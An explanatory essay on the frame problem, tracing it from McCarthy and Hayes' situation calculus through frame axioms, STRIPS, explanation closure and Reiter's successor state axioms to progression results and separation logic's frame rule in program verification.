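# The Frame Problem: Relevance, Finite Specification and the Limits of Self-Audit

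## What is the frame problem, and how did McCarthy and Hayes come upon it?

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating, in formal logic, everything that an action does not change. An action alters a few things and leaves nearly everything else as it was. Painting a block red, for example, changes its colour but not its position. People take it for granted that the block stays where it is, but a machine that reasons by formal logic can conclude only what its premises imply, so those premises must also cover what stays the same. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes came upon and named the problem in 1969, while working out how a computer could plan by proving that its plans would succeed.

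Philosophers later used the name for a broader problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* traces the first significant mention in philosophy to Daniel Dennett in 1978, who wanted to know how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly true as it acts. This led to the closely related question of how any reasoner finds the few relevant facts among the many it has. Solving the logicians' problem does not answer that question, and much of the disagreement over whether anyone has "solved the frame problem" comes from confusing the two.

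### Proof and its limits

A deduction starts from premises, which are sentences taken as given, and moves by fixed rules to a conclusion. The rules guarantee that the conclusion is true in every world in which all the premises are true. So describing a single world, however far-fetched, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow.

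First-order logic is the standard language for such deductions. It has names for objects, predicates for properties and relations (`has(Mary, Key)`), functions that make new names out of old ones (`home(Mary)`), an equality sign, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, found it suitable for expressing facts about the world, and most work on the frame problem uses it or an extension of it.

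Deduction in this language is monotonic. In McCarthy's definition, if a sentence p follows from a set of sentences A, and a larger set B contains A, then p also follows from B, so adding premises never removes a conclusion. Mathematicians depend on this, since a theorem should still hold after somebody proves another one. Everyday reasoning is not monotonic. You might conclude that your neighbour is in because her lights are on, then drop that conclusion on hearing that she leaves them on when she travels.

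Logic also has a computational limit. Some classes of yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no single program halts with the right answer to every question in the class. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in all cases. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong in that case.

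The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* describes Turing's result that no general method solves the Entscheidungsproblem, the problem of deciding whether a given statement of first-order logic is provable. A program can list everything that follows from some premises, so it will eventually reach any conclusion that does follow. If a conclusion doesn't follow, the search may run forever, and no program can recognise all such cases.

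### A program that acts on what it can prove

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that stores its knowledge as sentences in a logical language, looks for a course of action that it can prove will reach its goal, and then carries it out. They divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world in a form from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part finds those solutions and decides what to do. Most earlier research had gone into the heuristic part, but McCarthy and Hayes addressed only the epistemological part.

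They even described a program with no heuristic part, the Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me". It never searches for a plan or a proof. A human experimenter gives it a proof one step at a time, and it checks each step. When the proof establishes that the program ought to do something, the program does it. If the experimenter cannot get the program to make a phone call, the cause is therefore not slow search.

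McCarthy turned the division into a test eight years later. He described a robot whose observations enter a database as sentences. The database otherwise grows only by deduction, and the robot emits output X whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears there. The theory in the database is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by the permitted deductions. It is heuristically inadequate if the deductions exist but no program could find them at a reasonable speed. McCarthy thought that most AI formalisms of the day were epistemologically inadequate.

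An epistemologically adequate representation must also be able to express the facts people actually have. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that a description of the world as particles and forces may be true and still give no practical way to say that John is at home. They tried to do better with the situation calculus, a formalism that needs only a few notions.

A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the situation calculus uses facts about situations, including situations that never happen. For example, if someone offers Mr Smith $250 for his car, he can reason about the situation in which he has sold it and decide not to sell, without specifying many of its details, such as his mood or how soon he would get back to the office.

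A fluent is a function of situations, so its value can differ from one situation to the next. For example, `raining(x, s)` is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and `time(s)` is the time in s. Some facts are written without a situation because they don't depend on one. `fits(k, sf)` means that key k fits safe sf in every situation.

The third notion is `result(p, σ, s)`, the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. It lets one write laws about the effects of actions. For example, if a person in s is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with the key. Sequences of actions are expressed by nesting, so the situation that results when p does a and then b, starting from s0, is `result(p, b, result(p, a, s0))`.

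McCarthy and Hayes had some reservations about `result`. How someone would feel tonight if they were going to challenge a man to a duel tomorrow depends on what would make them do it. Since an action that nobody is going to perform may lead to no definite situation, McCarthy and Hayes held that `result` belongs only to certain representations of the world. They called this a blemish. The trouble that followed had more to do with a simpler feature of the notation. Each action produces a new name for a new situation, and everything known about the old situation stays attached to the old name.

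### The telephone call

The trouble came up while they were busy with something else. They were trying to express the fact that you must know a safe's combination in order to open it, and had introduced a function for a person's *idea* of the combination, so that knowing it means having an idea that matches the real one. To show the device at work a second time, they took a person p who looks up q's number in the phone book and then dials it. The premises "appear to be" these, here in English:

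1. In the starting situation s0, p has the phone book.
2. The phone book lists q.
3. In any situation, if p has the phone book and it lists q, then after p looks q up, p's idea of q's number is q's number.
4. In any situation, if q is at home and p has a telephone, then p's dialling q's number leads to a situation in which they are in conversation.
5. In s0, q is at home.
6. The object called Telephone is a telephone.
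7. In s0, p has Telephone.

These premises do not prove that looking up and dialling leads to a conversation, although they look complete. Let s1 be the situation after the lookup. Premises 1, 2 and 3 imply that p has the right number in s1, so dialling p's idea of the number amounts to dialling the number. Applying premise 4 to s1 then requires that q be at home and p have a telephone in s1. Premises 5 and 7 establish these facts only for s0, and no premise carries them over to s1.

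In a world where opening a phone book makes every nearby telephone vanish, all seven premises are true but there is no conversation. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premises, and no search for a proof can succeed, however clever it is. The Missouri program would be right not to accept the conclusion. In McCarthy's later terms, the theory is epistemologically inadequate, even for a case that a child would find too obvious to discuss.

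Premise 6 causes no trouble because McCarthy and Hayes wrote `telephone(Telephone)` without a situation, so a telephone in s0 is still a telephone in s1. They treated q's number in the same way. Declaring a fact permanent avoids the frame problem for that fact, but this works only if the fact is permanent, and whether p has a telephone can change.

They repaired the proof by rewriting premise 3. In the new version, if q is at some place y, p has some object x, p has the phone book and it lists q, then after the lookup q is still at y, p still has x, and p's idea of the number is correct. With q's home as y and Telephone as x, premise 4 applies to s1 and the proof works. McCarthy and Hayes called the added hypotheses "quite ad hoc", and tailoring the premise to a single proof does cause two problems. First, the new premise preserves the location of q, the person p looks up, but not that of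 p. If p is standing at a safe with its key in hand, consults the phone book and then wants to open the safe, the law about keys and safes can't be applied, because nothing implies that p is still at the safe. Second, the new premise is weaker than the old one. Unless the other premises place q somewhere, we can no longer show that p learns the number.

### Counting what does not happen

One lookup needed two extra clauses, and longer plans need more. McCarthy and Hayes noted that for n actions and m fluents, there can be as many as mn such clauses. These are usually called frame axioms, and each is a formula stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged.

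A household robot with 50 actions and a vocabulary of 400 fluents has 20,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes five fluents, 250 pairs need a statement of the change, and the other 19,750 need frame axioms to specify that the action leaves the fluent unchanged. Each additional fluent can require up to 50 more frame axioms.

In a world with several objects, even an action paired with a property it changes can need a frame axiom, because the action may leave that property of other objects unchanged. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, axiomatised the moving and painting of blocks. Two axioms state that a moved block ends up at its destination, provided the way is clear and the block is not too heavy, and that a painted block takes on the colour of the paint. Four frame axioms state that moving a block changes no colours and no other block's location, and that painting a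 block changes no locations and no other block's colour. Two actions and two properties thus require four frame axioms, the full mn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example with a single object, where two frame axioms suffice, and accordingly gives the general number as "almost" the product.

The axioms are hard to maintain as well as numerous. Moving a block leaves its colour unchanged, unless you move it into a pot of paint. In a monotonic logic, adding this exception as a new axiom produces a contradiction, because the old axiom still implies that the block keeps its colour and the new one implies that it doesn't. Someone has to rewrite the old axiom instead, and do so again whenever they think of another exception.

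### The remedies of 1969

McCarthy and Hayes offered three ways out, none of them worked through. The earliest in the paper is the source of the name. They proposed to attach a number of fluents to a "frame" and to describe an action by giving the fluents that it changes, with the presumption that all the others stay put. The model was the assignment statement in programming languages such as ALGOL. When a program executes `x := 5`, the variable y keeps its value, and no programmer writes a line to ensure it. A person's walk from x to y then becomes

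`location(p) := tryfor(y, x)`

where `tryfor(y, x)` is y if p can get there and x if something bars the way.

McCarthy's 1987 draft spells out why this works. Write `contents(v, s)` for the value of variable v in state s, and `assign(v, a, s)` for the state that results from giving v the value a. Two of the general axioms do most of the work:

`contents(v, assign(v, a, s)) = a`

`v ≠ w → contents(w, assign(v, a, s)) = contents(w, s)`

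The second line is in effect a single frame axiom for all actions and fluents. Because of the condition v ≠ w, one has to prove that two fluents are different before using the axiom. For 400 fluents, this seems to require 79,800 separate inequalities. McCarthy noted that a number of axioms proportional to the number of fluents is enough and left the method as an exercise. One solution is to give each fluent its own number, which takes 400 axioms, and derive the inequalities from arithmetic.

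The larger problem is that fluents, unlike a program's variables, are not independent. In his 1980 notes, *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, McCarthy considered blocks described by `on(x, y)`. Adding a second predicate, `above(x, y)`, means that an action specified as changing only `on` will change `above` as well. One can declare some fluents primary and compute the rest from them, but outside the blocks world it is often unclear which are primary. If Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, for example, whether Pat's car and clothes went too depends on whether this was a trip or a permanent move. By 1987 McCarthy had a further objection. He wanted machines that could learn facts one at a time, as people do, but anyone telling such a machine about a new fluent would have to know which frame to attach it to.

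In his 1980 notes, McCarthy derived the name "frame problem" from the "frame of reference" in physics, with the independent aspects of the world as coordinates. Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, in *The Two Frame Problems*, supposed that it came from the frames of a film strip, each situation being one picture. The 1969 text fits McCarthy's account much better, because it likens the frame to a state vector. Marvin Minsky used "frame" for a different idea, a stock pattern into which situations fit, and McCarthy complained in 1977 that this had confused matters.

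The second remedy uses the sentence operators `normally`, `consistent` and `probably`. McCarthy and Hayes devised them for a related difficulty, the endless number of things that can go wrong with a phone call, and thought that many frame difficulties "might be handled in a similar way". The reasoner keeps a growing list of sentences. If a sentence Φ is consistent with the list, the reasoner may add `consistent(Φ)`. From `normally(Φ)` and `consistent(Φ)` it may infer `probably(Φ)`. For example, dialling the number of someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation. If nothing on the list rules the conversation out, the reasoner concludes that it will probably take place. If the list also contains the sentence that the phone system is "kaput" and a law that nobody gets through on a kaput system, the conversation is no longer consistent with the list, and the reasoner may not draw the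 conclusion. In the original puzzle, the single sentence that people normally still have after an action what they had before it could replace many frame axioms.

This gives up monotonicity, since a longer list can support fewer conclusions. It also runs into Turing's result, because adding `consistent(Φ)` certifies that no contradiction will ever follow from Φ and the list, and a search for a contradiction that doesn't exist may never end. McCarthy and Hayes saw this at once and called it "a non-computable rule". As a fallback, they suggested accepting `consistent(Φ)` only when a particular proof procedure can establish it. A program can follow that rule, but it will miss some consistent sentences, and then it will fail to conclude that p still has the telephone even though nothing contradicts it. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless", but the default logics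 of the following decade grew from much the same thought.

The third remedy uses the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactual reasoning. After every action, everything that was true in the old situation is carried over to the new one, and the action's effects are added. The result is often inconsistent, for example when it places a block both on the table and on the shelf. Rescher's theory gives a way to restore consistency, and the fluents that must be given up to do so are exactly those that the action changed. McCarthy and Hayes had not investigated this remedy in detail. In first-order logic it would have the same computational difficulty as the second remedy, because one must still determine when the set of sentences has become consistent.

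### Three questions under one name

McCarthy later conceded, in *The Frame Problem Today*, that the 1969 paper had not explained the problem clearly enough, and suggested that "persistence problem" might be a better name. By then writers were using "frame problem" for at least three questions.

The phone call example raises the problem of how to state non-effects, that is, how to write down what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. This is the technical frame problem. It belongs to the epistemological part of AI and does not depend on the machine's speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as more or less solved.

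A theory can pass that test and still require a lot of computation to work out what actions leave unchanged. Suppose a robot needs to know whether a block is still red after a thousand actions. Even with a perfectly concise theory, it might have to carry the colour forward through a thousand steps of proof. McCarthy argued that the robot can avoid this if all the actions were moves and the theory can describe sets of fluents and sequences of actions. It can then prove that a sequence of moves affects only locations, and settle the colour in one further step. This shortcut depends on the world having some order. McCarthy foresaw that somebody would prove a "damnfool complexity theorem" for the case in which it is completely random which actions affect which fluents. In that case a reasoner may have to trace every fluent through the whole sequence, but a human would do no better. In practice,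 programs mostly follow what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy of updating the entries an action is known to change and leaving the rest of the database untouched.

The remaining question is how a reasoner finds what is relevant. McCarthy and Hayes didn't face it in the telephone example because they selected the relevant facts by hand. They picked seven premises from everything one might know about p, q, phone books, telephones and the weather, and when the proof failed they immediately saw which two facts were missing. A machine with a few million stored facts would have to make that selection itself, and neither a compact notation for non-effects nor a quick way of deriving them identifies the relevant facts. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett acknowledged that McCarthy and Hayes had coined the term "frame problem" for a narrow problem of representation, but he used it, with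 apologies, for the broad problem, which Hayes had called "the whole pudding". "Relevance problem" is a less confusing name for the broad problem.

Published definitions differ in which of these problems they cover, as the ones collected by Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues show. Jon Doyle's (1979) is about updating one's beliefs efficiently, which is a matter of computation. Raymond Reiter's (1980) requires that frame axioms appear in neither the representation nor the reasoning, so it covers both stating and computing. Bertram Raphael's (1976) is about maintaining the right "informational context" while solving a problem. That comes close to the relevance problem, and to a wider sense of "frame" as the facts, categories and assumptions a reasoner uses when drawing a conclusion.

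Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues distinguished two frame problems, a computational one for precisely defined worlds and a conceptual one for the everyday world, whose categories have no sharp boundaries. They classed both the surplus of axioms in the blocks world and the difficulty of playing perfect chess as computational, because both are matters of time and space. Yet they granted that the rule for a winning chess position is easy to write but infeasible to calculate, whereas the difficulty in the blocks world is the number of axioms. This difference is a good reason to treat chess and the blocks world separately, because shortening the list of axioms need not make any calculation faster.

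## Can logic say what stays the same without listing it?

Logic can say what stays the same without listing it, but only if somebody lists every way each thing can change. Most actions change very little, so this list is far shorter than a list of non-changes. Some researchers put the list inside the logic and others put it outside, and a world with only two actions is enough to compare these approaches.

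### Painting and moving a block

Suppose a robot can paint blocks and move them. It is the only agent, so its name can drop out of the notation, and `result(a, s)` is the situation that follows when it performs action a in situation s. Two effect axioms describe what the actions achieve:

`colour(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s))`

`position(x, p, result(move(x, p), s))`

After the robot paints x with colour c, x has colour c. After it moves x to p, x is at p. To keep the example short, both actions always succeed.

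In situation s0, block A is red and in the house. The robot paints it blue, which leads to s1, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to s2. Anyone would expect the block to still be blue in s2. The effect axioms imply that A is blue in s1 and in the garden in s2, but not that it is blue in s2. In a world where blocks turn green whenever they move, both axioms are true and the block in the garden is green.

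The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, closes the gap with two frame axioms:

`colour(x, c, s) → colour(x, c, result(move(x, p), s))`

`position(x, p, s) → position(x, p, result(paint(x, c), s))`

The first axiom implies that the block, which is blue in s1, is still blue in s2. With more than one block, further axioms have to state that the blocks the robot isn't handling don't change, as in McCarthy's version with four blocks.

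The description so far also doesn't imply that block A stops being red when it becomes blue, because the logic allows a block to have two colours at once. A full description must therefore cover what an action makes false as well as what it makes true. It must also cover the fluents that stay false as well as those that stay true, so Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number of facts about non-change at roughly 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, twice the figure that McCarthy and Hayes gave.

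### Grouping the facts

Hayes returned to the problem in *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), where he compared several partial solutions. One is to sort facts and actions into groups. If moving belongs with positions and painting belongs with colours, both frame axioms can be replaced by a single rule that an action leaves every fact outside its own group unchanged. The rule fails when an action belongs to two groups. For example, moving an object into a pot of paint changes both its position and its colour.

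Hayes also considered a relation of causal connection between things. A fact about an object stays true after an action if no causal connection leads from what the action changes to that object. Painting A does not change B's colour because A has no causal connection to B. Hayes argued that any general solution would need a theory of causes. But the reasoner then has to establish that connections are absent, and 1,000 objects form 999,000 ordered pairs, nearly all of them unconnected.

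Robert Kowalski found a more mechanical way to reduce the number of frame axioms in 1979. Schubert (1990) mentions it in a footnote to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. If the notation treats fluents as objects, as in `holds(colour(A, Red), s)`, each action needs only one frame axiom instead of one for every fluent. For example, the axiom for moving x is that every fluent except the position of x stays unchanged. Each axiom still has to name its exceptions, and the reasoner still has to apply one at every step.

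### STRIPS moves the update out of the logic

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner designed at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that pushed boxes around. An earlier program by Cordell Green had treated planning purely as proof. To get box B to place b, it tried to prove that there is a situation in which B is at b, then took the plan from the proof. It needed an axiom stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and it might have to apply this axiom after every movement just to establish that a box had not moved.

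STRIPS keeps a world model, a set of logical formulas about one moment. Each action has a precondition, a delete list of formulas that may no longer be true afterwards, and an add list of formulas that become true. The journal version of Fikes and Nilsson (1971) gives the example of pushing an object k from m to n. The precondition is that the robot and k are both at m. The program deletes these two facts and adds that the robot and k are both at n. It assumes everything else in the model remains true.

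Painting A from red to blue works the same way. The program deletes `COLOUR(A, Red)`, adds `COLOUR(A, Blue)` and leaves `POSITION(A, House)` unchanged. When it then moves A to the garden, it replaces only the position, so A is still blue even though nobody has written a frame axiom.

The drawback is that no sentence of the logic states the assumption that whatever an action's delete list omits stays true. Nilsson and Fikes acknowledged this, calling the update "a special extra-logical mechanism". STRIPS uses its theorem prover only within a single world model, to check whether an action is applicable or the goal has been reached. If a designer leaves an entry off a delete list, the model will contain a falsehood that doesn't come from any premise of the theory.

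A model may contain formulas that the program derived from others, such as one stating that two boxes are next to each other, derived from their positions. If one box moves, the program must delete that formula too. Fikes and Nilsson separated primitive predicates, such as `AT`, from the rest, and attached to each derived formula a record of the primitive formulas it depends on. The delete lists then need to mention only primitive facts. This handles relations that the program can compute from the primitive ones, but indirect effects in general are a larger problem.

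### Asking what could have caused a change

In 1987 Andrew Haas turned the question round. Frame axioms start from an action and list what it leaves alone. Haas started from a change and listed the actions that could have produced it. Schubert developed the idea and named such statements explanation closure axioms. For the colour of a block, the axiom is:

`colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬colour(x, c, result(a, s)) → a = paint(x, d), for some d`

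In words, if a block stops having some colour, then the robot must have painted it.

We can now prove that A is blue in the garden. Suppose it isn't. It was blue in s1, so it lost that colour in the step from s1 to s2, and by the axiom, that step was an act of painting. But the step was a move, and a move is not an act of painting. So A is still blue. The proof uses no axiom about how moving affects colours, and it would also work for walking, whistling or any action added later, as long as the new action doesn't recolour things.

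The proof relies on moving and painting being different actions. In first-order logic, two names can refer to the same thing, so unique-names axioms must state that `move(x, p)` never equals `paint(y, c)`, and that two acts of painting are equal only if they have the same block and the same colour.

Schubert argued that closure axioms are about as short as the effect axioms. Effect axioms amount to statements such as "an object changes colour if someone paints or dyes it", and closure roughly changes "if" to "if and only if". He presented this argument as intuitive and empirical because it depends on how people naturally describe the world. He also argued that closure axioms are worth having anyway. When the grass is wet, people immediately think of rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, and a machine needs the same sort of knowledge to understand stories.

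Another advantage is that closure can leave a question open. Suppose a robot drops a cup and doesn't know whether the cup is fragile. Schubert's axioms imply that if the cup broke, the robot dropped it, but they don't settle whether it broke. If we instead assumed no change wherever the axioms permit it, we would conclude that the cup survived and therefore wasn't fragile, without evidence for either.

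Schubert's toughest case concerns two adjacent windows. When a robot goes next to the first, whether it is also next to the second depends on exactly where it stops, and no simple effect axiom covers this. He suggested an axiom that states only a necessary condition, that the robot comes to be next to an object only by going next to something that is not remote from it. The robot can then conclude that it isn't next to a window across the building, but not whether it is next to the adjacent one. To show why guessing could be dangerous, Schubert imagined a sniper across the street and a second window without blinds.

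He also used closure to justify STRIPS. In a simplified world where a stationary robot picks up, puts down, drops, paints and dyes objects, he proved that the robot can look up the most recent recorded value of `holding` and treat it as current. For any plan whose steps have provable preconditions, this lookup gives exactly the conclusions about `holding` that follow from the axioms. Leaving most of the database unchanged can therefore be both logically sound and fast, once somebody has written down what can change it.

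### One axiom for each fluent

In *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Reiter (1991) combined effect axioms and closure axioms into a single formula for each fluent, called the successor state axiom. In the subtitle, he described this as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)".

To construct one, take a fluent F and gather all its effect axioms. Let Pos be the condition under which action a makes F true, and Neg the condition under which a makes F false. The effect axioms reduce to the first two statements below. The other two express the assumption that the effect axioms have left nothing out:

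1. If Pos, then F holds after a.
2. If Neg, then F does not hold after a.
3. If F does not hold before a but holds after it, then Pos.
4. If F holds before a but not after it, then Neg.

Together they imply Reiter's general form:

`F(result(a, s)) ↔ Pos ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬Neg)`

F holds after a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make it false.

To see why, suppose first that F holds after a. If F did not hold before, Pos is true by statement 3. If F did hold before, Neg must be false, because otherwise F would be false after a by statement 2. Either way, the right-hand side is true. Now suppose the right-hand side is true. If Pos is true, F holds after a by statement 1. If F held before and Neg is false, F still holds, because by statement 4 it could have stopped holding only if Neg were true.

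The four statements also follow from the general form, provided that Pos and Neg are never true together. If an action satisfied both, F would be true according to the general form and false according to statement 2.

For the colour of a block, Pos is `a = paint(x, c)`. Neg is the condition that a paints x some other colour. The successor state axiom is therefore:

`colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬(a = paint(x, d) for some d ≠ c))`

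The axiom for `position` has the same form, with `move` in place of `paint`. Pos and Neg can't both be true here, because the unique-names axioms imply that painting x with c and painting x with a different colour are different actions.

This axiom replaces the effect axiom and all the frame axioms for colour. It implies that painting A leaves B's colour unchanged, since painting A is not an action of the form `paint(B, d)`. It also implies that A is no longer red once the robot has painted it blue, a conclusion that was missing at the start.

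We add a clause for the pot of paint, under which a block also takes on the paint's colour if the robot moves it into the pot. Somebody must still rewrite an old axiom, as with frame axioms, but only one for each fluent that the exception affects, and a program can regenerate it from the revised list of effects. The logic remains monotonic, and the assumption that the list is complete comes from outside the logic.

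### What the saving amounts to

In a domain with 100 actions and 200 fluents, where each action makes two fluents true and two others false, both approaches need 100 precondition axioms, one for each action, stating when the robot can perform it. Reiter's approach also needs unique-names axioms. These include 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 inequalities, one for each pair of different actions, and 100 axioms, one for each action, stating that equal actions have equal arguments.

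| | With frame axioms | With successor state axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect axioms | 400 | included below |
| Axioms about non-change | about 40,000 | included below |
| Successor state axioms | none | 200 |
| Precondition axioms | 100 | 100 |
| Unique-names axioms for actions | none | 5,050 |
| Total | about 40,500 | 5,350 |

The saving is large, but smaller than a comparison of 40,000 with 200 suggests, and most of the remaining axioms are trivial statements that one action is not another. Numbering the types of action, as one can number fluents, replaces these 4,950 inequalities with 100 axioms and reduces the total to 500. In practice, a program can compare the names instead.

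Having fewer axioms helps little if each one is very long. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, point out that the length of a successor state axiom grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions that can change its fluent. In this domain, 400 effects spread over 200 axioms average two each. This brevity depends on the world, or on choosing fluents that suit it. If every action affected every fluent, successor state axioms would save little.

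They also need deterministic actions. Brachman and Levesque give the example of tossing a coin, which makes either `Heads` or `Tails` true. No condition guarantees that the toss makes `Heads` true, so there is nothing to write for Pos. Schubert's windows present a similar difficulty, because his closure axiom for them gives only a necessary condition for a change, while Reiter's equivalence requires one that is both necessary and sufficient.

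### Rewriting the question, or updating the facts

A successor state axiom also provides a method, called regression, for answering questions about the future. Regression rewrites a question about the situation after an action as a question about the situation before it. Repeating this step eventually produces a question about only the starting situation.

To decide whether A is blue in s2, the reasoner works backward from the last action. That action, `move(A, Garden)`, is not an act of painting, so by the colour axiom A is blue in s2 if and only if it is blue in s1. The action before it was `paint(A, Blue)`, so the axiom makes A blue in s1 whatever its colour was in s0, and A is therefore blue in s2. A question about B's colour in s2 would reduce to what colour B had in s0, which the reasoner would look up. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) notes that regression is sound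 and complete for theories of Reiter's type, meaning that it produces no wrong answers about the result of a sequence of actions and misses no right ones.

Regression can take a lot of computation. Each step replaces a fluent with a formula that may mention several others, so the question can grow exponentially over a long sequence of actions. Claßen and Liu (2026) also point out in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* that the reasoner has to start again for each new question. The alternative is progression, which updates the stored facts once after each action and then uses them to answer every question.

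Progression is much like a STRIPS update when the robot knows every fact about its world, but it is harder when the robot has only partial knowledge. Suppose the robot doesn't know what colour A is, but knows that the key is in the drawer if A is red and under the mat if it isn't. The robot then paints A blue. It can't keep the two conditional sentences as they stand, because A's colour no longer indicates where the key is. It shouldn't discard them either, because it still knows that the key is in one of the two places.

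The robot should "forget" the old colour. It writes what it knew twice, once with "A is red" replaced by "true" and once with it replaced by "false", and joins the two versions with "or". The first version reduces to "the key is in the drawer" and the second to "the key is under the mat". The robot then adds "A is blue" to the combined statement and discards the original. Forgetting c facts this way requires up to 2^c cases.

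Some actions can change infinitely many facts, so no one can list every case. We must instead state that there is some way the old facts could have been that fits both what the robot knew before the action and what it knows now. This statement quantifies over relations as well as objects, so it belongs to second-order rather than first-order logic. Lin and Reiter (1997) proved in *How to Progress a Database* that, for certain theories, first-order logic cannot fully express what the robot should know after the action.

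Lin and Reiter also considered a simpler definition, under which the robot keeps all the first-order sentences about the new situation that follow from its old theory. They conjectured that this sometimes loses information, and the question stayed open for more than ten years. Vassos and Levesque (2013), in *How to progress a database III*, proved the conjecture by constructing a case where information is lost. The loss concerns questions that range over later situations, since the definition preserves the answer to every first-order question about the new situation alone. They also proved that the simpler definition is correct for a large class of questions about later situations.

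These results limit what an agent can store after it discards the past, but they don't affect the successor state axioms. An agent that keeps its original facts and a record of its actions loses no information and can still use regression.

Many ordinary actions avoid this difficulty because their effects are local, meaning that they change only facts about the things named in the action's description. Repainting A from red to blue is an example if the description names both colours. Liu and Lakemeyer (2009) proved that for such actions the updated facts can always be expressed in first-order logic and computed by a program. Claßen and Liu bounded the size of the updated facts by a multiple of 2^c(n + m), where n is the size of the stored facts, m the size of the successor state axioms and c the number of facts that the action can change. With a fixed vocabulary, c has a constant bound, so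 the result grows only linearly with the theory. For two wider classes of action, they showed that growth is polynomial under reasonable assumptions. These bounds cover only a single action, however, and a constant factor applied at each of a thousand steps can still become very large.

Claßen and Liu also found restricted languages in which progression preserves decidability. One is first-order logic with only two variables. If the stored facts are written in this language and the actions meet certain conditions, the updated facts are in it too, so a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows from them.

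### The frame rule in software

A program that writes to one memory cell leaves the others unchanged, and anyone proving a program correct has to establish this over and over. Tony Hoare's logic for programs, from the 1960s, uses statements of the form `{P} C {Q}`, which means that if P is true before command C runs, Q will be true when C finishes. The logic worked well for simple variables but badly for pointers, variables that hold the addresses of memory cells. Two pointers may hold the same address, so a change made through one can change the value read through the other.

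Suppose two pointers, x and y, each point to a cell containing 0, and a program writes 2 through x. Afterwards, y still points to a 0 if the pointers hold different addresses, but to a 2 if they hold the same address. Ordinary "and" can't distinguish these cases, because "x points to 0 and y points to 0" is true in both before the write.

Separation logic adds a connective, written `*` and pronounced "and separately". `P * R` is true if one can divide the memory in question into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. The logic has a frame rule, which allows the following inference:

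from `{P} C {Q}`, infer `{R * P} C {R * Q}`

R is the frame, the part of memory that C doesn't touch. For the two cells, the Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* starts from a statement about one cell:

`{x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}`

This means that if x points to 0 and the program writes 2 there, x points to 2. The frame rule then gives:

`{y ↦ 0 * x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {y ↦ 0 * x ↦ 2}`

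The cell at y keeps its 0 without anyone having written an axiom about y. The rule's side condition is that C must not modify any variable that R mentions. If C made y point somewhere else, the old cell would still contain 0, but `y ↦ 0` might be false.

O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang described the frame rule as one for introducing frame axioms, and O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, confirms that its name is a homage to the frame problem in AI. The rule is safe because `{P} C {Q}` in this logic requires P to cover every cell that C accesses, except those C allocates itself. If C accesses any other cell that P leaves out, the statement is false and has no correct proof.

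O'Hearn's example is a procedure that deletes a tree by deleting the left branch, then the right branch, then the root. Its specification covers only the tree. If memory holds just the tree when the procedure starts, it is empty when the procedure ends. While the procedure deletes the left branch, the frame rule guarantees that the root and the right branch stay intact. Without the rule, the specification would also have to describe everything the procedure leaves alone. The same locality lets tools check a large program piece by piece. Facebook's Infer, which grew out of this work, was catching thousands of bugs a month by 2019.

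Engineers now apply separation logic to the standard library of the Rust programming language. Rust's compiler normally guarantees that programs use memory safely, but it can't do so for code marked "unsafe", and *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors produced more than 50 proofs in the first year with VeriFast, a tool based on separation logic that they use for data structures with many pointers. They also wrote 725 test harnesses by hand for Kani, a tool that suits simpler code. In October 2026, Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues, in *Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code*, used separation logic to verify parts of the memory system of ACE, a security monitor, including the component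 that allocates memory pages.

### A fixed vocabulary and a complete list of causes

All these methods need a list of what can cause a change. In STRIPS it is in the add and delete lists, in explanation closure it is in the possible explanations, and in Reiter's axioms it is in Pos and Neg. In separation logic it is the memory that a command's precondition covers. Software is the favourable case because the programming language's definition settles which instructions can alter memory, and one can prove that a piece of code stays within its part of memory. But the proof assumes an idealised machine. On some real memory chips, rapid repeated access to one row can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect known as Rowhammer.

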